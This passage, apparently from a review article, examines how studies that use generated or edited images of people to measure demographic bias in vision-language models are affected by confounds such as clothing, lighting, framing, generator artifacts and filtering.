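Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of clothing directly in *StylisticBias*, using generated people. They made 500 faces with Google's Imagen 4, all against a plain white background. They then used an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to change one feature of each image at a time, such as glasses, hair, tattoos or clothing. Six open models described each person by choosing one description from each of 25 pairs, such as "wealthy" or "poor". Kolli and colleagues measured how much each edit changed the share of favourable choices.

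Clothing changed the answers more than any other kind of feature. Worn or distressed clothes typically moved the share by 17 percentage points, and formal business clothes by 12. For comparison, the average difference between men and women on a question is about 6 points.

However, the clothing pictures show the whole body, while the originals show only the head and shoulders, so the measured shifts include the effect of the different framing. The average shifts for four of the eight styles, in percentage points, suggest that the framing matters.

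| Clothing | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | +8.5 | +12.6 | +16.3 |
| Smart casual | +8.2 | +12.6 | +17.3 |
| Casual | +2.1 | +5.4 | +9.7 |
| Streetwear | −6.7 | −2.2 | +1.7 |

The shift rises by 6.5 to 9.1 points from young to elderly faces for every clothing style, including streetwear. Kolli and colleagues conclude that age amplifies the effect of clothes, but an increase that hardly depends on the clothes probably has another cause. It could be the full-body view, or the lower scores that older faces start from, which leave more room to rise.

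Comparing two outfits, both shown at full length, removes most of this problem. Business clothes add 6.4 points over casual clothes for young people, 7.2 for middle-aged people and 6.6 for elderly people. About 7 points is therefore a better estimate of γ for business clothes, and it barely varies with age. The effect of clothing also varies little with body type. Business clothes add about 28 points over worn-out clothes for thin people and 30 for obese people.

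These figures allow a rough estimate of the confounding. In the older audit by Zhang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion drew unrequested suits on men 16 percentage points more often than on women. If the people without suits wore casual clothes, a 7-point response to the difference in clothing would turn that imbalance into a measured gap of about 1 point between men and women. If they wore visibly worn clothes, the gap would be 4 to 5 points.

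The estimate also depends on the question. Across all the edits, the models' answers changed most on whether someone was stylish or wealthy, and hardly at all on whether someone was honest or loyal. Kolli and colleagues did not ask the models whom to hire. Clothing therefore probably affects answers to VIGNETTE's questions about status more than answers to its questions about morality.

A feature can change the gap between two groups' scores even when both groups have it equally. In pictures that kept the original framing, multiple piercings lowered men's scores by 2.3 points and raised women's by 1.1. If every person in a test had multiple piercings, women's scores would rise by 3.4 points relative to men's.

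Clothing colour also affects how models describe people, but bright colours don't consistently make the descriptions more positive. In *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of people at work in 102 occupations and made white, red and blue versions of each. They asked eight models to "describe this person objectively" and scored how close in meaning each description was to words for competence and warmth. Descriptions of the red versions scored higher on competence than those of the blue versions for all eight models, but lower on warmth. Descriptions of the white versions scored higher on warmth than those of the red versions, also for all eight models.

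The effects are modest. For most models, the competence difference between the blue and red pictures was between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations of the differences between paired pictures. The cause of the effects is unclear, because the blue pictures were also slightly darker than the white ones, and the edits may have changed facial expressions. An objective description of someone in red will also probably contain the word "red", which can move the score without any judgment of the person.

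### Lighting, pose and expression

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024), Hausladen, Knott and colleagues used 18,000 generated faces in which age, gender, race, smiling, lighting and pose vary independently. They measured how closely CLIP matched each face with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person", then compared pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The scores differed most between individual faces within the same demographic group, which is a good reason to test many different people.

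Lighting and pose mostly changed how well an image matched positive and negative words in the same way. Flat lighting, for example, raised the match with both. The correlation between the two was 0.93 for lighting and 0.79 for pose. Hausladen and colleagues take this to mean that lighting makes a face easier or harder to interpret, rather than making the person seem better or worse.

If this also holds for models that answer in words, the tester's choice of score matters. One of VIGNETTE's scores is how often the model picks an identity for a positive trait minus how often it picks that identity for the negative counterpart, such as "unfriendly". A lighting effect that raises both rates would largely cancel in this score, but it could still affect answers to a question that asks only whom to hire. The effect of a smile would remain in both cases, because a smile changes how the person comes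 across.

The lighting result is compatible with that of Hirota and colleagues, whose brightness changes hardly moved the gap. They brightened or darkened whole photographs by at most 12% of the available range, and did so at random for both men and women. A model can respond strongly to lighting and still show no change in the gap if the lighting changes equally for both groups. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the gap would change if a generator lit one group differently. Even the faces that Hausladen and colleagues used, which came from a carefully balanced set, differed slightly in brightness by race and gender.

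### Generated pictures as such

A tested model might also respond to the fact that a picture is generated, whatever it shows. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, tested for this by generating a counterpart to each of a set of real photographs. GPT-4V described the photograph, GPT-3.5 corrected the description using human annotations, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated several candidates. Gao and colleagues discarded candidates with missing or extra objects and kept the closest match. They then asked models whether particular objects were present.

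LLaVA-1.5 answered 90.0% of one set of questions correctly on the real photographs and 84.4% on the generated ones. Qwen-VL fell from 86.1% to 78.4%. Both also said "yes" 6 to 7 percentage points less often on the generated images. LLaVA-1.5's scores imply that it confirmed 80% of the objects that were supposed to be in the generated images, down from 91% in the photographs, and wrongly reported absent objects at almost the same rate, about 11%, in both sets. That pattern does not clearly fit Gao and colleagues' description of the result as increased hallucination. Some of the objects LLaVA-1.5 failed to confirm may have been malformed or missing in the generated images despite the filtering. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that models react to an image being generated, apart from errors in what it shows. The models and the generator are also old.

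Other models appear to favour generated pictures. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that systems that search for pictures matching a text tend to rank generated images above real ones. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) compared real web photographs with generated pictures using three automatic quality scorers trained on human ratings. All three gave higher average scores to pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had made from the photographs' captions, though for one the difference was negligible (3.79 against 3.76). If a tested model responds to pictures in a similar way, it could favour whichever group the generator draws more attractively.

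A more recent experiment used generated pictures for in-context learning, in which a user shows a model a few solved examples before the real task. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave models captioned pictures of people, then asked for a caption of a new photograph. Examples of men alone tended to increase the models' errors about women's gender, and examples of women alone tended to increase errors about men's. The effect was much larger when models had to choose between "his" and "her". It was absent when they answered questions about a picture, which is the format most bias tests with generated images use.

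In their final experiment, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia replaced the example photographs with pictures that FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had generated from the same captions, and measured the difference between the error rates for men and women. With four examples, the difference shrank for three of four models, and the two generators gave similar results. For Idefics3, it fell from 2.82 points with real examples of men to 2.40 with FLUX examples. With eight examples, the pattern was less regular, and the difference for Idefics3 grew slightly when the FLUX examples showed women.

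Because the captions in the examples stayed the same, the experiment shows that the pictures in the examples matter. It does not show that a test with generated people would find less bias, because the models captioned only real photographs. The generated examples may simply have contained less distracting detail.

Most of the models also mentioned gender less often after seeing generated examples. This alone can reduce the number of errors, because a caption that uses "person" counts as correct, so the results above include only captions that mentioned gender. But a more cautious model may name the gender only when it is obvious, which makes the remaining captions easier to get right. The reductions in errors were also small, at most 0.9 points. In the same study, one model's result with eight real examples of men had a standard deviation of about 1 point across five runs.

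### When the response cancels between groups

A response to generated pictures does not distort a comparison if it is the same for both groups. Suppose that being generated changes the average answer by δ₁ for the first group and δ₀ for the second. The measured gap then becomes

β + γ(p₁ − p₀) + (δ₁ − δ₀).

A model's reaction to generated pictures doesn't change the gap between two groups if it is equal for both, however large it is. For example, if the model answers "yes" 6 percentage points less often for both groups, the gap stays the same.

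Image defects will not affect all groups equally if the generator draws one group worse. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' surveys rated pictures of majority groups higher in quality. Distorted faces are a confound if they are more common in one group, just as suits are. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, match people on other demographic traits (age, gender and race), but this does not guarantee that the generator draws them equally well. Even equally common defects can produce a difference if the tested model reacts to them more strongly in one group.

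The limits of the answer scale can also stop an equal effect on both groups from canceling out. If two groups would score 95 and 90 out of 100, and polished pictures add 10 points to each, both reach 100 and the real 5-point gap disappears. Showing two generated people side by side avoids this problem if the model compares them on an underlying scale with no maximum, because an equal bonus does not change which person ranks higher.

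Mixing image sources within a pair is riskier than using one source for both images. If one image is an untouched photograph and the other has been edited with an image editor, the measured gap between them includes the tested model's full response to editing.

The experiments on real and generated pictures do not establish how large δ₁ − δ₀ is. Gao and colleagues studied objects, and Sirotkin and colleagues averaged their quality scores over whole collections. The closest evidence comes from Hausladen and colleagues, who found that six overall bias measures for CLIP were similar on their generated faces and on two collections of real faces. This is mildly reassuring, but only for faces. The real collections also have confounds of their own, and similar overall measures can hide differences between particular groups.

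## Holding the scene constant in fully generated images

If two groups' pictures had the same clothes, rooms and lighting, the second term in the gap formula, γ(p₁ − p₀), would be zero, and the measured gap would come only from the people. Researchers have tried four ways to approximate this without photographs of real people: adjusting a face inside the generator, making several prompts share one layout, redrawing only the person in a finished scene, and generating people and scenes separately and then combining them. In all four, some features can still change with the group.

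### Moving through a face generator's internal coordinates

The oldest method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of generator that predates diffusion models. A GAN turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the space of all such lists is called its latent space. Nearby lists produce similar pictures, so a tester can change a face gradually by changing the numbers in small steps.

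Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), used this to test gender classifiers. They had people label a sample of generated faces for skin colour, hair length, age and other attributes, and fitted a linear model for each one. The model for attribute j predicts it from the latent vector z as n_j · z + b_j, so moving z in the direction n_j changes the attribute fastest. The directions for different attributes overlap, however, and a step towards darker skin may also change the hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore replaced n_j with a direction v_j at right angles to the directions of all the other attributes. For a step of size s and any other attribute k,

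n_k · (z + s·v_j) = n_k · z,

so the predicted value of attribute k stays the same. This holds only for attributes that people have labelled, and only for the linear models' predictions. The picture itself can still change in other ways.

The researchers used the generator StyleGAN2 to make 1,000 grids of eight faces, combining two skin colours, two hair lengths and two genders. Annotators then labelled each face for perceived gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and realism. The analysis used these labels instead of the intended values because some faces meant to be women looked like men to the annotators. After the researchers removed unsuitable pictures and faces that looked like children or teenagers, 5,335 faces remained.

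Earlier researchers had used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of portraits of members of parliament, to show that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers that both repeated this pattern on the portraits, but skin colour had no consistent effect on the grids. Errors on the grids depended on gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup, and error rates were higher for women with short hair than for women with longer hair. Almost no light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, so hair length probably explains part of the apparent effect of skin colour. An engineer relying on the grids would add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, rather than adding dark-skinned women as the portraits would suggest.

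This does not show that gender classifiers in general are unbiased. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran only their own two models on the grids, not the commercial ones. StyleGAN2 also tends to generate white faces, and a face altered to have darker skin may keep features of the original lighter face, which would make the groups look more alike than they do among real people.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), extended the method to models that decide whether two pictures show the same person. They made six versions of each starting face, a man and a woman for each of three racial groups (white, Black and East Asian). Of the 1,000 starting faces, they kept 100 whose versions looked realistic, matched the intended groups and differed from one another. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of all 600 faces in the same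 steps. Finally, they replaced everything except the head with white, which removes clothing and rooms but limits the test to heads.

The faces formed 48,000 pairs, and nine annotators judged whether each pair showed the same person. These judgments and the ratings of single faces totaled about 555,000 annotations. All three recognition models that Liang and colleagues tested made the fewest errors on white faces. When the two pictures in a pair differed in age, all three did worst on Black men. Gender differences were less consistent.

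In this case, the results for race from the controlled faces largely match those from photographs. *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces* (Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies of face recognition often found better performance on male and light-skinned faces. The correct answers for the controlled faces came from people, which may be a weakness because people tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own demographic group. Liang and colleagues saw no sign of this in the annotations, though they could not ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world.

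Hausladen and colleagues tested CLIP on an extended version of the same face set, and the control made group differences clearer. In the generated faces, CLIP's match between Black women and words for competence fell steeply with age. The photographs in FairFace and UTKFace showed no clear trend of this kind. Variation in expression, lighting and pose may have hidden the pattern in the photographs, or the generator may change something besides age when it makes Black women's faces older.

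### What human labels can correct

Balakrishnan and colleagues found two unintended changes. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well. This probably explains why longer hair did not seem to increase errors on men, since a beard makes a man easier to classify. Earrings also tended to appear when the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman.

The annotators had labelled beards, so the researchers could include them in a regression, which in effect compares faces with the same beard label. They had not labelled earrings. In the additive model, let γ be the tested model's response to earrings. The regression then removes the effect of beards, but its estimate for the demographic attribute is

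β + γ(q₁ − q₀),

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of the two groups with earrings among faces with the same beard label. Labelling more faces for beards does not help, because the regression attributes the effect of earrings to the group that wears them more often.

Once someone notices the earrings, annotators can label them, and the researchers can then adjust for them in the analysis and steer away from them in the latent space. Being able to make these corrections is a strength of the method, but nobody can list every relevant feature in advance. Liang and colleagues' annotators rated skin type, gender, expression, age and how fake each face looked, but not brightness, which differed slightly between the groups.

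Even when a feature is known, labeling it may not be enough to adjust for its effect. If every long-haired man has a beard, no regression can separate the effects of long hair and beards, because there are no beardless long-haired men to compare. If annotators often miss light stubble, the adjustment removes only part of its effect. Adjusting can also remove too much. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn against including features that the attribute itself influences. Beards are a difficult case when the attribute is gender, because they are part of what makes a person look male.

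### Sharing attention between prompts

GAN methods work best on faces. To show people at work, *SocialCounterfactuals* used Stable Diffusion with Prompt-to-Prompt. Hertz and colleagues developed this technique so that changing one word in a prompt would not alter the whole picture.

Prompt-to-Prompt generates images from the original and changed prompts in parallel, using the original image's cross-attention weights for both. *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025), a survey of such techniques, calls this "word swap". If "male" is changed to "female" in a prompt for a doctor, "female" affects the areas that "male" did, and "doctor" affects the same areas as before. The general layout therefore carries over. But the new prompt still determines what each word contributes, so the content of any area can change, including areas outside the face.

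Sharing weights for most of the steps keeps the pictures similar but may prevent a large change in the person. No single setting works for every prompt, so the researchers generated each set of pictures 100 times and randomly varied the proportion of shared steps between 10% and 90%.

A set contains one picture for every combination of two attributes, for example 12 pictures for six races and two genders. With 260 occupations and four ways of starting the caption, this gave 312,000 sets and 5.4 million pictures. Three filters then removed most of them:

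| Sets remaining | Race and gender | Physical traits and gender | Physical traits and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 104,000 | 104,000 | 104,000 |
| After CLIP similarity filter | 13,147 | 7,254 | 958 |
| After filter for unsafe content | 13,035 | 7,149 | 932 |
| After CLIP attribute filter | 7,936 | 5,052 | 836 |

The first filter required a CLIP similarity of at least 0.2 between each picture and its caption, and between the pictures in a set. It removed 99% of the sets that combined physical traits with race, probably because these had 30 pictures each and so more chances to fail. The last filter checked whether CLIP could recognise the requested attributes. In the race and gender sets, CLIP had to identify the gender in all 12 pictures but the race in only nine. The filters left 13,824 sets and 158 of the 260 occupations.

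In *SocialCounterfactuals*, human annotators checked 1,200 pictures from before the last filter, 100 for each combination of race and gender. They found that 90.8% showed the right occupation, gender and race. In 5.2%, they could not tell the person's gender, usually because the person faced away. The generator failed to draw a requested woman in 2.2% of the pictures and a requested man in 0.8%, and in 1.0% the person was out of frame or out of focus. Of the pictures meant to show Middle Eastern women, 12% did not show a woman, compared with 1% to 5% for women of other races. After the last filter, the share of correct pictures rose to 97.5%.

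These figures show that the pictures mostly contain what the captions requested, but not that everything else stayed the same within a set, as a counterfactual test requires. In the researchers' own example, Stable Diffusion responded to "football player" by drawing American football for white, Black and Latino people, and soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. Each picture could pass as correct, but the sport, kit and ball change with race. In pictures of hairdressers and barbers, the client often had the requested race instead of the worker.

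The last filter may even favour sets with more unwanted changes. Race is probably easier to recognise in sets with fewer shared steps, where the generator can change both the person and the scene more. The similarity requirement between pictures works against this, but it does not apply separately to clothing or background.

The researchers left out religion because "Christian", "Atheist" and "Agnostic" gave nearly identical pictures, and where religions did look different, Stable Diffusion had mostly changed the person's race.

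Checking by hand is feasible for a smaller collection. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used the generator Midjourney to make 50 scenes, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They generated one acceptable picture, used Midjourney's variation command to change the person, and compared the four versions themselves. They accepted small background differences that a human viewer would consider irrelevant. They concede that such differences may affect a model, but argue that a model whose bias grows with small changes has a problem anyway. That is a fair point about reliability, but it does not help with attribution, because if the changes happen to favour one group, the measured gap will look like a response to race.

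### Redrawing the person in a generated scene

Inpainting regenerates only a marked region of a picture, so it keeps the background more constant than shared attention does. Lui, Chia and colleagues, in *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2024), applied it to five occupations: car mechanic, chef, pilot, doctor and firefighter.

The researchers first generated 5,000 to 10,000 pictures per occupation with Stable Diffusion XL, without naming a race. A vision-language model checked each picture for the right occupation, distorted limbs and realism, and they kept about 2,000 of the best. Other software outlined the person, and an inpainting model redrew that region four times, each time with one of "Black", "Caucasian", "Asian" or "Indian" added to the prompt. They kept a set only if a race classifier trained on the FairFace photographs assigned all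 four people to the intended groups. The final collection has 1,200 sets for each occupation, or 24,000 pictures in total.

A useful feature of this design is that the white person is redrawn too, so all four groups' pictures have been through inpainting.

Crowdworkers checked 4,000 of the pictures. They saw no obvious defects in the person in 85.1% of cases and agreed with the intended race in 91.0%. Pictures of mechanics had obvious defects most often, with 77.4% free of them. The rates were similar across races, so a difference in visible quality is a less likely explanation for the results.

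However, the marked region covers the whole person, so the inpainting model also redraws the clothes, hair, expression and pose. The prompts mention a white coat and stethoscope for doctors and a jacket for chefs, but no clothes for the other three occupations. Lui and colleagues also found that the person's apparent gender sometimes changed. When a pilot changes from a white man into an Indian woman, comparing the two images tests two attributes at once.

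They then had CLIP-type models choose the right occupation from a list of similar ones. Accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower for pictures of Black people than for those of white people, and 3.2 points lower for both East Asian and Indian people. The background cannot explain these gaps, because it is the same in all four pictures, but differences in clothing, expression or gender could. To check for gender, Lui and colleagues made a smaller collection with the gender named in every prompt, and the four models ranked in the same order on their fairness score. This is weaker evidence than a stable gap would be, because the ranking could have stayed the same even if naming the gender had halved the difference between races.

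The fairness score cannot separate the effect of race from the effect of redrawing the scene. For each set of four pictures, it takes the standard deviation of the probability that the model gives the correct occupation. The score is 1 minus the median of these standard deviations. Four different drawings of the same white firefighter would also produce some variation and lower the score.

### Composing scenes from separate parts

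Shared attention and inpainting both try to keep a finished scene from changing. Melange (Rezaei et al., October 2026) avoids this problem by generating the scene and the people separately with FLUX. Its scenarios come from BBQ, a text benchmark in which two people appear in an ambiguous situation and the model has to answer a question about them. For example, a reporter interviews a teenager and an older adult about technology, and the model is asked who is out of touch. The text doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is always "unknown".

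They wrote a description of each location and used it to generate an image without people. For each character they generated 50 candidate images, and a Qwen vision-language model rejected any that contained a second person, a hidden face, nudity or a cartoon style. If fewer than 25 images passed, they added words to the prompt and tried again. The same type of model then tagged each person's age (child, teenager, adult or elderly), gender (male or female) and race (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other).

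The tags determine which characters can appear together. In a scenario about wealth, the two characters must have the same age, gender and race tags. In a scenario about age, only gender and race must match. Annotators checked the pictures and removed pairs in which they noticed unintended differences. For each of 12,640 scenarios, Rezaei and colleagues combined two characters with a scene ten times, producing 126,400 pictures.

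This controls the background better than VIGNETTE does. Both people stand in the same room, which the generator drew without any information about who would be in it, so neither can benefit from a nicer kitchen. Matching also prevents pairs in which the wealthy character is a white man and the poor one is a Black woman.

The people themselves are less well controlled. Two adults can be 25 and 60, and the category "other" covers very different people. When annotators add words to a difficult prompt, one identity gets a longer description than another. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they did not explicitly control facial expression or clothing colour, and that the generator could vary both systematically between groups. This is more accurate than the claim in their introduction that human validation eliminates biases from the generator.

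In a separate check, Rezaei and colleagues asked seven models which of the two people belonged to a given group. The models had to choose one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score for religion was 0.848, the lowest of the seven categories but far above chance. If a model either recognises the answer or guesses, this corresponds to recognising it about 70% of the time. Religious belief has no reliable appearance, so a picture can show it only through visible signs. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the generator added clothing or headwear, and they conclude that the religion scenarios partly test responses to these signs.

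How much these leaks matter depends on the score. Melange's main score is the share of "unknown" answers. An expression that leads a model to pick someone lowers this score even if the expression is equally common in every group. A second score is the share of a model's choices that follow a stereotype, and it averages 0.725 for answers based on the picture alone. Expressions and clothes can raise that score only if they are linked to the groups.

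### Filtering with another vision model

Every diffusion-based collection described here except Fraser and Kiritchenko's relied on a vision model to discard bad pictures. With millions of candidates there is little alternative, but a filter can introduce an imbalance that was not in the generated images.

Suppose a generator draws a visible stethoscope on half of the doctors in each of two groups, white men and Black women. The filter accepts every doctor with a stethoscope and every white man without one, but rejects half of the Black women without one because it does not recognise them as doctors. Of 100 pictures of Black women, 75 remain, and 50 of those (67%) have stethoscopes. Among white men the share is still 50%, so the filter has introduced a difference of 17 percentage points. Discarding the whole set when one picture fails, as *SocialCounterfactuals* did, helps only if the pictures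 in each set either all show a stethoscope or all lack one.

The filter also removes the hardest pictures. A tested model that shares the filter's weakness would have failed on many of the rejected pictures of Black women, so its measured gap will be smaller than on the unfiltered set.

*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined CLIP as a filter for DataComp CommonPool, a large web collection of pictures and captions. CLIP removed data linked to some demographic groups at higher rates, including groups that were already underrepresented.

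*SocialCounterfactuals* used CLIP to filter its generated pictures, then tested CLIP as one of six models. CLIP and FLAVA showed the least skew in which groups they ranked highest for prompts such as "a construction worker". CLIP's role in the filtering could explain its low skew, but FLAVA had no such role and did just as well. The researchers acknowledge that CLIP may have introduced bias and point to the higher share of correct pictures after filtering. This shows that the filter removes errors, not that it treats groups equally. They also found similar test results before and after the last two filters, which is better evidence against such bias. But that comparison does not cover the first CLIP filter, which had already removed 93% of the sets.

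Lui and colleagues addressed a similar concern by repeating their test on sets whose starting picture all the tested models had classified correctly, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. This repeat test checks the filter on the starting pictures, but not the FairFace filter, which may favour people who look most typical of their group.

Melange has the same conflict, because 12 of the 23 tested models belong to the Qwen family, which was also used to filter and tag the people. If the tagger wrongly gives two people the same race, a related model may also fail to tell them apart, while an unrelated model might succeed. The results show no obvious advantage for the Qwen models. Some gave "unknown" almost as often with pictures as with text, but others gave it much less often with pictures, and two models from other families also showed little decline.

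Ramesh and colleagues provide some direct evidence about how a filter's accuracy varies. They generated 4,800 faces in eight combinations of sex and ethnicity and applied 19 edits to each, such as adding glasses or making the person look younger. A detector built on CLIP removed distorted faces. GPT-4o and an age estimator then checked that the requested attribute had changed and that the others on their list had not. Only 15,542 of the 91,200 edited faces passed these filters. People examined 751 of these faces, and at least one annotator confirmed 75% of them.

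The confirmation rate varied by group. For the edit meant to make people look younger, annotators confirmed the change in none of the 15 faces of Black men, Black women and Indian men that the filter had accepted, but in 16 of 25 for the other five groups. This is one of the most extreme results among the 19 edits, and the annotators may have misjudged some ages. Still, a tester who trusted the filter would have compared successful edits in some groups with failed ones in others.

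Checking the accepted pictures cannot reveal which good ones the filter rejected. Ramesh and colleagues came closest to measuring this for distortion. People labelled nine unfiltered edited images for each combination of edit and group, and the researchers used the labels to set a separate detector threshold for each combination, so that the detector caught at least 97% of the distorted faces. This keeps visible defects rare in every group, but the detector could still reject many undistorted faces, and may do so more often for one group than for another.

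## Editing only the person in a real photograph

A tester can start with a real photograph, whose room, clothes, lighting and pose did not come from a generator, and make two edited versions, one showing a man and the other a woman. If the rest of the image stays the same, p₁ − p₀ is zero for every feature outside the edited region, so none of those features can create a measured gap by itself. Only the redrawn region can still vary with the demographic attribute, so researchers have tried to make it smaller.

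### Replacing the whole person

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, started from 11,541 COCO photographs that each contain one person and have captions indicating that person's gender. They cut out the rectangular box around the person, gave it to the image editor InstructPix2Pix with instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman", and pasted the result back. Editing the whole photograph had produced worse pictures with a lot of invented detail. They used four instructions for each gender, each at two strengths, to make 16 versions of each photograph.

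Many of the edits were poor or still showed the original gender, so a filter used CLIP to find the 50 people, real or edited, who looked most similar to each edited person. It accepted the edit if more than 8% of the 50 were real and more than half had the intended gender. Only 3,973 photographs had an accepted version for both genders. CLIP recognised the intended gender in 95.5% of the final pictures, up from 83.9% before filtering, but this is a generous test because CLIP was also used to select them.

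The box contains the person's body, clothes and some of the background, and InstructPix2Pix could change any of these. Smith and colleagues warn that asking for a more feminine person may produce pink clothes, and asking for a more masculine person may produce a beard.

Smith and colleagues then used five CLIP-type models to search the pictures with gender-neutral captions, and measured how far the top 25 results departed from an even mix of men and women. Their scores are on a logarithmic scale. When converted to percentages, they show that the more common gender made up roughly 62% to 66% of the results on a balanced set of the original photographs, and 62% to 64% on the edited set. They conclude that bias scores for such models largely reflect backgrounds and other context rather than gender.

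Both versions of an edited photograph have the same background outside the box, so that background cannot by itself rank one version above the other. Yet the imbalance hardly fell. The remaining imbalance must come from inside the box, either from the person's gender and clothes or from accidental differences between the two edits. Accidental differences could explain a good part of it, since even in a random ranking of balanced photographs, whichever gender is more common in the top 25 makes up about 58% of it on average.

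### Repainting only exposed skin

To keep the clothes fixed as well, Sirotkin and colleagues let the generator redraw only exposed skin, in a method they call Pinpoint Counterfactuals. It works in five steps:

1. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to people.
2. If it finds anyone, a second model marks the pixels that show skin.
3. The software keeps only the pixels that both models marked. (The paper describes this step as an intersection, but its formula has the symbol for a union, which would cover the whole person.)
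4. It widens the marked region slightly to allow for errors at the edges.
5. The inpainting model BrushNet redraws the region, guided by the rest of the picture and a short prompt such as "A photo of a woman".

The prompt is short to limit the words that could trigger the generator's associations. Sirotkin and colleagues made a male and a female version of each of 606,041 web photographs, about 1.2 million pictures. The pictures scored slightly lower than real photographs on automatic measures of realism. In a bias test of a CLIP model, the pictures closely reproduced one gender gap found with real photographs but greatly understated another.

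Hair stays outside the mask, so a short-haired man in a suit becomes a short-haired woman in the same suit. This keeps the two images closely matched, but it can leave the person's gender unclear. If the tested model still classifies the woman as a man, the test will show no gap even if the model is biased.

The mask limits where the generator can draw, but Sirotkin and colleagues found that within that area it may add makeup to women and beards to men. Makeup is then a possible confound, as a suit is. Sirotkin and colleagues give no counts of added makeup or beards, so the size of the problem is unknown.

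Some other artifacts are easier to spot. If a photograph shows several people, the method gives them all the same gender, so a picture of a man interviewing a woman would become one of two men or two women. The faces of people who are not upright sometimes come out distorted, and the method occasionally adds a digital camera to the picture for no apparent reason.

### Editing the face by instruction

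In FOCUS, a dataset from January 2026, Chen and colleagues edited only the face. They chose eight real photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They then made ten versions of each of the 48 photographs, one for every combination of five races (white, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern) and two genders, for a total of 480 pictures. The test excludes the originals, so a model never compares an unedited photograph with an edited one.

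FOCUS edits photographs with Google's Nano Banana Pro (gemini-3-pro-image-preview), a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. The prompt is to change only the person's facial appearance and to keep the background, clothes, posture, expression, approximate age and lighting. Hairstyle and accessories may change if the new face would otherwise look wrong. FOCUS uses no mask, so it relies on the editor to follow the prompt, whereas Pinpoint confines the inpainting to marked pixels.

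Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2 on three tasks:

- **Forced choice.** The model sees two versions of the same photograph and chooses who appears to earn more, who appears better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Each question has 2,160 pairs.
- **Multiple choice.** The model sees one picture and picks one of six salary brackets or one of four levels of education.
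- **Salary recommendation.** The model plays a hiring manager, receives an occupation, a short biography and a picture, and answers with a salary. Fifty biographies for each occupation give 24,000 combinations.

The detailed results cover four models for the forced choices and three for the salary recommendations. DeepSeek-VL2 often gave the same multiple-choice answer regardless of the picture, so its average gaps were uninformative.

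In the forced choices about income, the models favoured men over women. White men did especially well, and Black women often lost to every other group. On the question about directions, the models favoured women over men. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to choose men, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed.

The table shows how one-sided these choices were. For each pair of groups, Chen and colleagues calculated how often one beat the other, then averaged the distance from an even split. The maximum, 50 percentage points, would mean that the same group in each pair won every time.

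| Question | Average distance from an even split, by model | Comparisons discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears to earn more | 38 to 43 points | 13.4% |
| Who appears better educated | 18 to 42 points | 9.4% |
| Whom to ask for directions | 18 to 29 points | 35.0% |

These effects are very large, but they don't show that the models would treat people this unequally in a real decision. The forced-choice prompt instructs the model to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. A model can therefore give stereotyped answers here without using the same stereotypes in real decisions.

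Comparing nearly identical pictures in pairs also magnifies small differences, because a slight but consistent difference can decide every comparison. A win rate close to 100% therefore shows that a preference is consistent, but not that it is strong. If a generator artifact made one group's faces a little less cheerful, that alone could make them lose most comparisons.

To exclude answers that depended on the order of the pictures, Chen and colleagues showed the model each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept the comparison only if the model chose the same person both times. This rule and refusals removed 19.2% of the comparisons, and refusals made up 87.3% of those removed. Refusals were most common for the question about directions, where the share of comparisons kept also differed by about 11 percentage points between races. The remaining answers may therefore misrepresent how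 the models respond to some groups. The counts add up to 6,480 comparisons, which is the number for one model, so the discard rate for any other model could be quite different.

Gaps were less certain in the other two tasks, whose prompts do not mention stereotypes. In the multiple-choice task, all four models with usable results chose higher salary brackets for men than for women, and most non-white groups received lower brackets than white people. But when Chen and colleagues resampled the photographs to estimate uncertainty, the gender gap was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the race gap in four.

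The direction of the gaps in recommended salaries varied by model and occupation, and the largest gaps were for CEOs. With all occupations pooled, race differences were statistically significant for Llama (p < 0.001) but not for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) or Gemini (p = 0.47), and gender differences were not significant for any of the three. Pooled gaps can cancel out if they run in opposite directions in different occupations. Gemini's recommendations did differ by race for cooks, nurses and teachers.

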